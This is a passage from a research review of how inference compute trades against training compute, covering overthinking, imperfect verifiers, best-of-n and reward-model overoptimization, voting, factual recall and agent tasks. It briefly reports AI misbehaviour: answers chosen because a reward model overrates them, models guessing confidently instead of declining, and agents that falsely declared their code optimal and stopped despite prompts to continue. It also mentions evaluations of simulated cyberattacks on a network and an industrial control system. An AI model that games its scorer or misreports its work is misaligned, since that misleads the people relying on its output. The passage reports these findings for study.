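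Scores can rise with token use for reasons other than a return to longer thinking. The Alignment Forum post *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* points out that larger tasks take more tokens because they involve more work. A benchmark that mixes small and large tasks will therefore show scores rising with the token limit even if the model works with the same efficiency throughout. The post suggests comparing a model's cost with the cost of human labour on the same task. Chess measurements mostly avoid this problem because they fix the compute per move, not per game.

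### Thinking past the right answer

On easier mathematics, extra thinking often doesn't improve accuracy. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) cut a reasoning model's thinking short at various lengths. On GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy was about as high with 256 thinking tokens, the smallest budget tested, as with no limit. This might be because a model can sometimes continue working in its visible answer after its thinking is cut off. On the harder AIME problems, accuracy never stabilized, partly because some reasoning never reached a conclusion.

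*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how much thinking models do after their accuracy peaks. For six open models, it stopped 16 chains of reasoning per question at successive points and sampled 16 answers at each point. On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after the point of highest accuracy. A model that could stop there would save about one and a half doublings of thinking.

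However, the model does not detect when it has reached that point, and some of the later thinking may be checking that would have caught a mistake in another attempt. In the same experiments, models with more redundant thinking did not necessarily lose more accuracy, so most of this overthinking may waste compute without making the answers worse.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Theoretical models of thinking compute often assume that extra length can't make answers worse. *Think More or Read More?* (2026), for example, reasons that a language model with a larger allowance can always write the same short chain as before. The language model could do so, but it may behave differently when given more room.

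In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In the simplest, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many fruits it has, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without extended reasoning, but only about 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. With irrelevant Python code instead of probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with more reasoning.

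Models went wrong in their reasoning by repeatedly returning to the irrelevant details and trying to use everything in the prompt. Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. Models recognised the paradox and started on its complicated solution. o3 did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

A third task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor (correlation 0.73), but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer. Showing it examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this. Longer reasoning did harm mainly without such examples.

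Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they asked for a particular thinking budget. In the natural one, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, a loss of about 294 Elo. This drop appeared only in the natural set-up, so it doesn't show that length caused the errors. A model may write more because an attempt is already going badly. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting task is better evidence because it appeared in both set-ups.

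These tasks were chosen to expose failures, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests didn't fall with longer reasoning. Longer reasoning also didn't cause much trouble on an older collection of tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones. More training and more thinking therefore seem to fail on different tasks, even if they can otherwise replace each other.

Returns can also shrink when a question is difficult, even if it contains no trick. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine models on eight kinds of task, including calendar planning and navigation. Extra inference compute helped more on some tasks than others, and it helped less as problems became more complex. Using more tokens didn't necessarily raise accuracy.

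### Deeper search can also play worse

Game researchers found a similar problem decades earlier. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that for a large class of artificial games, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

The search is minimax, which evaluates the positions at a chosen depth and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. In Nau's games, every position is a certain win for one side, and the evaluation makes independent random errors. In the simplest case, each position has two moves and the evaluation outputs only "win" or "loss". If the opponent is choosing between two moves that both lead to wins for us, one false "loss" makes minimax score the position as a loss. A small error rate roughly doubles with every two extra plies, from 1% to 2% to 4%. Eventually all the moves tend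 to get the same value, and the program has to choose between them at random.

Chess engines evidently don't behave like this, and researchers have offered several explanations:

- The most common one, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), is that nearby positions have similar values. A side that is a rook ahead usually remains ahead for several moves, whereas neighbouring positions in Nau's trees can have opposite results by design.
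- Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, compared an evaluation that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree with one that recognised them at various depths. Deeper search made play worse with the first and not with the second. Chess has checkmates and other clear wins at many depths.
- Small numbers of moves and finely graded evaluations also help, according to a summary of earlier work by Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*.

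Search in chess can help even when the evaluation contains no information. The Chessprogramming wiki cites a 1994 experiment by Don Beal and Martin Smith in which deeper search played better even with random numbers in place of evaluations. The usual explanation is that the best of many random numbers tends to be high, so the search favours positions that offer more moves, and these are often good.

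In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations even in real games where looking further ahead made decisions worse. These occurred in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle.

Nguyen and Ramanujan extended the result to Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in AlphaZero. They proved that in games where every move except the best one loses, it can get worse with more search even if its evaluations are perfect. However, their proof requires an extreme amount of exploration. With 1,000 nodes, the exploration setting would have to be above about 8,500, while programs normally use a value near 1. Their experiments are more relevant because the same problem appeared in a range of artificial games under less extreme conditions.

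The comparison with language models is loose, since distraction by irrelevant details differs from independent errors in a tree. But in both cases, extra computation can amplify a flawed judgement when nothing checks it. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) suggests that training can help. An audio model's accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning before training, and was erratic after ordinary reinforcement learning. When training rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for inefficient thinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with chains of only about 35 to 40 tokens.

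## What happens when no exact checker exists?

Few questions people ask a language model come with a proof checker or a complete set of tests. Some other method has to choose among the sampled answers, and it will sometimes choose a wrong one. The more often it does, the less training the extra samples can replace.

### A verifier that passes 5% of wrong answers

Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. In 1,000 attempts, a model that is right 10% of the time produces 100 right answers, all of which pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. An accepted answer is therefore right 100 times in 145, or 69% of the time. If the model is right 1% of the time, an accepted answer is right 17% of the time.

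As with incomplete unit tests, drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't raise either number. Getting a passing answer takes about 7 attempts on average for the stronger model and 17 for the weaker one.

Passing the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/0.05, or 20. The stronger model's odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, and the weaker model's from 1:99 to 20:99. Both gains equal 520 points on the Elo scale. In Hex, ten times more training multiplies a player's odds by 18. If training improved a language model's odds at the same rate, this verifier would provide the same gain as slightly more than a tenfold increase in training compute, however many answers the model drew.

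The verifier does allow some substitution, since the weaker model with it (17%) beats the stronger one without it (10%). But it can't catch a stronger model that uses the same verifier, or any model that is right more than 17% of the time in one attempt. Only a better verifier would help:

| Wrong answers that pass | Accepted answers that are right, stronger model | Accepted answers that are right, weaker model |
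|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |

### Code with incomplete tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, measures this ceiling in real models. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks with unit tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same tasks. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to check which accepted programs were correct. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

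Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For several of them, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so unlimited sampling would not have closed the gap. A second set of programming tasks, MBPP, showed the same pattern. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that all the models could reach through repeated sampling.

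Sampling can also do harm if a wrong program is worse than no program. The paper includes a simple model of this, with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B. The language model solves 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is a hard one, so later attempts are riskier. The formulas give:

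| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of accepting a right program | Chance of accepting a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt isn't worth making. On the actual HumanEval data, assuming a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. When wrong programs were assumed to do less harm, the best number was much higher for some models.

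### Picking the highest score

Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score instead of passing or rejecting each one. Extra samples can make the result worse, even if wrong answers carry no special penalty, because they make it more likely that the reward model will score a bad answer too highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as n grows. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's preference labels and used them to choose among a language model's answers.

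To describe how strongly best-of-n selects, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones. Rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of n × u^(n−1). Averaging the natural logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

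KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so the divergence grows slowly even when the number of samples grows quickly. With d as the square root of KL, the gain in true quality followed

R = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Quality rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at twice that d, or four times the divergence. If the peak is at 10 samples, for example, the formula implies that about 740 samples are no better than one. If the peak is at 100 samples, that point is about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment that went up to 60,000.

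Simple noise in the scores wouldn't cause such a fall. If the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality (itself normally distributed), a higher score would still mean a better answer on average, though by less than the score suggested. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

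Larger reward models did better, and α and β changed smoothly as the number of parameters grew. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Two sizes are weak evidence, but the result suggests that the reward model limits how many samples are safe to draw, and that training the answering model further doesn't raise that limit.

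### How much does the verifier need to learn?

Training the reward model is therefore another budget. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons between answers were hardly better than chance, but they had no clean law for larger amounts of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the best achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

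√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds log M, the reward model has too little information to make further selection useful. Since K grows with log n, a verifier needs far more data to make good use of far more samples. But going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Peak quality grew with the number of comparisons about as predicted. For the smallest reward model, though, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

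### A more cautious way to choose

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved why a best number of samples exists. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of an ideal answer by at most

C/n + ε√n

where C is larger when the model seldom writes good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error. The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because it is also more likely to contain an overrated one. The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so a reward model with errors eight times smaller can support four times as many samples.

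Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, calculates a threshold from the scores of the sampled answers, discards answers that score below it, and picks one of the rest at random, favoring those further above the threshold. An overrated answer with the top score is therefore no longer chosen every time. Huang and colleagues prove that drawing more samples can't lower the method's quality below a guaranteed level. They also prove that no method of choosing can remove the shortfall caused by the reward model's errors.

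They tried both methods on the school word problems of GSM8K, with Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model writing up to 8,192 answers to each. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
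| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the worst reward model, pessimism prevented the loss, but replacing that reward model helped far more. The comparison also slightly favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting for each test.

### Voting without a verifier

Majority voting needs no reward model, but Wu and colleagues proved that its accuracy has a ceiling, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. That share can be well above the share of questions the model gets right more than half the time, because wrong answers often differ from one another. In one set of samples analysed in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), the right answer was the most common one on 45% of problems but had an outright majority on only 20%.

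Voting can need many samples to pick the right answer. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 10 percentage points, about 600 votes are enough to be 95% sure of the right result. With a lead of 1 point, the same guarantee takes about 60,000. An exact checker needs only one right answer among the samples, even if a wrong answer is more common.

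Accuracy can also rise and then fall as votes are added. Take a test of yes-or-no questions on which the model is right 70% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half:

| Votes | Questions at 70% | Questions at 45% | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% | 62% |
| 21 | 97% | 32% | 65% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 100% | 0.1% | 50% |

The first few votes raise accuracy because the correct answer has a large lead on the easier questions, so a few votes are enough to settle them. On the harder questions, the correct answer trails only slightly, so it takes many more votes before the majority is almost always wrong. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits Lingjiao Chen and colleagues with showing this effect in 2024, and proves that for some mixtures of questions, accuracy would switch between rising and falling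 infinitely many times as votes are added.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, a vote of 64 answers lowered expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. A user who knew which questions the model tended to get wrong could skip the vote on those. The paper tested two ways of finding them that take little compute, the level of agreement among a few answers and the model's uncertainty about each token, but neither worked. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work directly for an essay or a business plan.

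### Combining weak verifiers

In the worked example, a second verifier with the same 5% error rate would multiply the odds by another 20 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. The weaker model's accepted answers would then be right 80% of the time instead of 17%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a system called Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges with up to 72 billion parameters each.

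Weaver weights each verifier's vote by its estimated accuracy. It has the right answers to only about 1% of the questions, so it estimates accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. If their mistakes are independent, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only if both can partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The agreement rates across all pairs are then enough to estimate how accurate each verifier is.

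Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The averages were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model alone | 72.7% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| At least one of the 100 answers right | 91.9% |

With Weaver, a model that doesn't reason at length matched OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that scored 86.7% with one answer per question. Weaver recovered most of the gain that an exact checker would have provided. This is the best evidence here that the ceiling on accuracy can rise substantially without an exact checker.

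But writing 100 answers and judging them with Weaver took about 35 times as much compute as writing them alone, or about 3,500 times as much as writing a single answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also got smaller gains as they added verifiers, because the verifiers shared some biases on hard questions. On a set of harder olympiad-style problems, Weaver had trouble finding the few correct answers, as we would expect from the worked example when a model is rarely right.

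To reduce the compute needed for verification, the researchers trained a single 400-million-parameter verifier to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added less than 1% to the compute used to write the answers. Training compute thus replaced thinking compute in verification. But the small verifier was trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest, so it might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

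### Letting the judge think

A verifier can also use test-time compute by reasoning about an answer before scoring it. This could raise the ceiling, which more sampling can't do. If longer reasoning cut the false-pass rate in the worked example from 5% to 2.5%, 29% of the weaker model's accepted answers would be right.

The evidence on whether models can usefully judge their own answers is mixed. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a method in which the model checks its own answers scored 78.1% on MATH-500 and 43.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 78.0% and 42.9% for a single answer. Asking the same judge for several scores helped a little, but less than adding different judges. In the programming olympiad experiments by Samadi and colleagues, however, a reasoning model that judged between groups of its own programs scored higher with more samples. Perhaps self-checking only helps much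 when the model is good at reasoning.

### When do more samples beat more training data?

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) answers this question exactly for a much simpler system. The task is to predict a number that depends on several inputs through a fixed linear rule, plus noise. A model learns the rule from n examples, then makes k random guesses around its estimate. A judge with its own, possibly wrong, version of the rule scores each guess by how close it is to the judge's prediction.

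If the system always takes the guess with the top score, that guess gets closer to the judge's prediction as the number of guesses, k, grows. In the limit, the model's own prediction has no effect and the error equals the judge's error. With a poor judge, there is therefore a best number of guesses, and going beyond it makes the result worse. The system can reduce this harm by sometimes choosing a lower-scoring guess, and it should do so more often when the judge is worse.

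With a perfect judge, the squared error falls as 1/k², where k is the number of guesses, so ten times as many guesses make it a hundred times smaller. Adding guesses then reduces the error more than adding training data if the model already has plenty of examples and the task has little noise. This advantage shrinks as noise increases.

The two slopes in the paper also give an exchange rate. If training compute is proportional to n and thinking compute to k, it is

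rate = X / (1 − 2X)

where X is proportional to the noise and to 1/n². At X = 0.1, the rate is 0.125. Doubling the training data reduces X to 0.025 and the rate to 0.026. Even with a perfect judge, then, the equal-performance curves aren't straight as they are in Hex. More training soon achieves almost nothing in this system, so very little extra sampling is enough to replace it.

Halder and Pehlevan also tested Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. Accuracy peaked at a limited number of samples when a general-purpose language model was the judge, but errors kept falling almost steadily with a process reward model for mathematics. They describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative, since no one has measured X for a language model.

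### Costly checking and fallible checking

Villalobos and Atkinson's rate of 1.45 for costly checking, which Epoch AI reprints, remains the closest thing to a general exchange rate without cheap checking. It is not much worse than the 1.18 of Hex and better than their average of 2 for cheap checking. But the trade spans only one order of magnitude of training compute, compared with three when checking is cheap.

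However, a check that takes a lot of resources, such as a car crash test, can be perfectly reliable, while a language-model judge takes few resources but makes mistakes. The figure of 1.45 doesn't account for wrong answers that pass the check. If the judge is bad enough, extra thinking compute could stop substituting for training compute well before it has replaced a factor of ten.

Weaver's results give a rough exchange rate. With verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 70.0% on the four tests, slightly above the 68.4% that Llama 3.3 70B scored with a single answer. If Meta trained both models on about the same amount of text, the larger one took nearly nine times the training compute. Writing 100 answers with the smaller model takes about 11 times the operations of writing one with the larger, which gives an exchange rate of 1.1. But each 8-billion-parameter verifier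 that reads all the answers adds as much compute as writing them took. Ten such verifiers would raise the rate to 2.2, not counting the compute used to train them.

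## Which kinds of task outside mathematics and code gain from longer thinking?

Most of the results so far come from games, mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong and can often be checked. In an essay for Forethought, Ord suggests that other tasks are likely to gain from extra inference if their solutions can be checked objectively and if people need methodical reasoning and a long time to do them. By this rule, a week-long project should gain a lot, while recalling a date should gain nothing.

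### Thinking harder about a fact

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, with no way to look anything up. They lengthened the thinking by raising an effort setting or a token budget, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure.

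Longer thinking hardly changed accuracy on the three question sets. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens at higher effort but scored about the same on all three. On FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. However, the 256-token limit had often cut off their thinking, and raising the budget to 2,048 brought no further gain.

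Longer thinking had a bigger effect on the share of questions that models got wrong instead of declining to answer:

| Model | Change in wrong answers on SimpleQA with longer thinking |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 points |
| o3-mini | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 points |

Almost all of this came from a change in how often the models tried to answer. When gpt-oss-20b thought longer, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. When Grok-3 mini made fewer errors, 93% of the errors it avoided became refusals rather than correct answers.

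In one chain of reasoning, gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005", invented some supporting details and gave the wrong year with fairly high confidence. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. They also report that the model's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the high-effort chains were over eight times longer, so the wrong answers appeared after more tokens than at low effort.

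### Why thinking can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody could work out from anything else. Everything the model writes depends on the question, its weights and chance, so any information about the answer has to come through the weights. Write A for the correct answer, W for the trained model, T for all the text it generates while thinking and R for its final response. For a given question,

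I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; W)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. More thinking makes T longer but can't raise the last term.

If the training text contained nothing about a stranger's birthday, a model's guess is right about once in 365 times, whether it thinks for ten tokens or ten million. If the model learned only the month, the chance is about one in 30, and longer thinking doesn't improve it.

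The board and rules of Hex determine the best move, just as the statement of a well-posed mathematics problem determines its answer, so the computation only has to work out what the given information implies. Thinking can also help a model recall a stored fact that it doesn't find at once, or combine several such facts, which may explain the small gains on FRAMES.

More training can add facts to a model, but raising its thinking effort improves factual recall much less. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the testing company Artificial Analysis has since revised. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon answered 58% of the revised set correctly, 10 points more than the earlier Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis measured a gain of only one point for GPT-5.5, from 56% at high effort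 to 57% at xhigh, the next setting up. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% at xhigh and 68% at max.

For recall, then, the equal-performance curve is close to vertical, and hardly any amount of thinking replaces training. (Google hasn't said how much of Carbon's gain came from extra compute, so this still gives no rate.)

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate. Of all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The rates for recent models at high settings differ enormously. The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

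| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

This table compares models rather than effort levels, so it doesn't prove that thinking causes guessing. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate at max effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Training evidently has a large influence on guessing. Effort made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra's net score (right answers minus wrong ones), which Artificial Analysis lists as 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh.

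### Looking things up

A search tool removes the limit that Zhao and colleagues proved, because each search can bring in information that the weights lack. They tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

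The gain with search equals about 83 Elo on the scale used earlier for chess and mathematics. Much of the compute went into finding and reading documents, which supplied some of the information that the model would otherwise have needed a larger training run to learn.

### Writing and professional work

Evidence on writing is thinner. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that human raters clearly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. The two models also differed in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

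GDPval-AA tests models on realistic professional tasks from 44 occupations and derives Elo ratings from blind comparisons of the finished work. Artificial Analysis rated GPT-5.5 at 1757 at high effort and 1777 at xhigh in April 2026, and at 1755 and 1769 in June. Xhigh's lead of 14 to 20 points means winning 52 or 53 comparisons in a hundred.

Changing the model made a bigger difference than raising the effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was 24 points behind GPT-5.5 at xhigh in April, and its successor, Opus 4.8, was 121 points ahead in June. That 145-point gain is at least seven times what GPT-5.5 gained from extra effort, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much additional training compute it took.

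Too little effort can still lower a model's score. GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on a later version of GDPval-AA, although it did better on most other tests. Astra took 24 turns (rounds of acting and reading the result) per task, while Sol took 45. Astra may have stopped too soon, but this again compares two different models, so the gap could have another cause.

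GDP.pdf tests reasoning over long professional documents and counts an answer only if it meets every criterion in a rubric. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon's score on this test fell from 33.4% at high effort to 28.0% at xhigh. The same increase in effort raised Neon's overall score on the company's nine-test Intelligence Index by about one point, so the extra thinking wasn't harmful in general. The drop on GDP.pdf could also be due to chance, since it comes from a single pair of scores.

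The full range of settings gives a better picture. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score on the same index, most of which consists of professional, scientific and software tasks. The last column gives approximate gains in Elo:

| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task | Elo per doubling of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.6 | |
| Medium | 52 | 6.9 | 67 |
| High | 55 | 9.8 | 41 |
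| Xhigh | 55 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Max | 57 | 22.2 | 15 |

Most of the gain comes from the first doubling. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol also scored 57, at about 15% of the cost per task.

Gains from longer thinking may level off on professional tasks because the model isn't given the rubric or comparison that decides its score. It has to evaluate its own memo or spreadsheet as it works, and its errors in doing so limit how much extra attempts can help. Health advice has the same problem. OpenAI's HealthBench grades 5,000 health conversations against physician-written rubrics, but a patient asking a question can't supply one.

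### Long tasks on a computer

An agent working in a terminal or a browser gets feedback that a memo writer doesn't. It runs a command and sees an error, or opens a page and finds that the form is missing. In one respect this is better than feedback from a simulator, whose predictions can be wrong. But a chess program can try a move, look at the reply and take the move back, while an agent usually can't undo sending an email or overwriting a file. A copy of a test machine can be restored, but a live website or a company's network generally can't, so the agent has to explore it without being able to reverse its steps.

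*Interaction Scaling* (2026) measured what this feedback adds. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks with the same token budget under four strategies:

| Tokens | Thinking only | Best-of-n | One agent with feedback | Proposer and reviewer with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 80% | 58% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 73% | 78% | 93% | 91% |

With 1,000 tokens, there was little room to respond to feedback, and sampling several answers worked best. With 5,000, the strategies that used feedback were clearly ahead, and with 20,000 they solved nearly everything. Thinking alone solved at most 87% of the tasks. Each task is worth almost 7 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the difference feedback made was much larger.

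The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the token budgets of frontier models on seven benchmarks (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The models received their scores as they worked in one condition but not in the other. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, scores were still rising beyond ten times the usual budget.

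For cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* explains how this steady gain can arise. On any one task, the number of tokens a model needs varies little between runs (on a logarithmic scale), so its chance of success climbs steeply around a certain budget. The average success rate rises smoothly because different tasks need different budgets. The chance of success on a single task rises more gradually with independent sampling, where going from 10% to 90% on a hard problem takes about 22 times as many attempts.

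In a harder test, AISI had seven models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau.

In the same experiment, using more tokens could replace only a little of the progress between models. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps of the network attack on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. If GPT-4o had matched the best gain measured, 59%, and this meant 59% more steps, ten times the tokens would have added about one step. If each further tenfold increase added another step, catching up would take about eight tenfold increases.

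That figure can't be taken literally. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, notes that new models often reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any level of spending, and in those cases there is no exchange rate to measure.

Long sessions also fail in ways that a game search doesn't. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that improve faster than repeated sampling at first, but fall behind it as their sessions get longer. Splitting the same budget into several shorter sessions can then work better. In one run, agents writing GPU code repeatedly declared their program optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. Restarting them didn't help, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

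### A smaller image generator with search

Image generators can also search. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Most such generators work through a grid, so the first tokens describe only the top left corner. The first ordered token instead gives a rough idea of the whole picture, such as "plant", and later ones add detail. Any number of ordered tokens can be decoded into a complete image.

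A verifier can therefore score an ordered picture after a few tokens. This makes beam search, which keeps the most promising unfinished versions, far more useful. Gao, Rezaei and colleagues compared an ordered generator with a grid generator that had the same data, architecture and training compute. Without search, the two generators' images matched the prompts about equally well. Best-of-n improved both by similar amounts, but beam search improved the ordered generator quickly and the grid generator only slightly.

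They then varied the size of the ordered generator from 212 million to 3.4 billion parameters, using best-of-n. With enough search, a 530-million-parameter generator beat the largest one run with little inference compute. Larger generators gained more as compute grew, and the best size scaled as inference compute to the power 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best generator is therefore 2.8 times larger and generates about 3.6 times as many images. In the mathematics experiments by Wu and colleagues, the same increase made the best model 6.9 times larger, and it wrote 1.45 times as many tokens. As the budget grows, more of it should therefore go into search for these images than for those mathematics problems.

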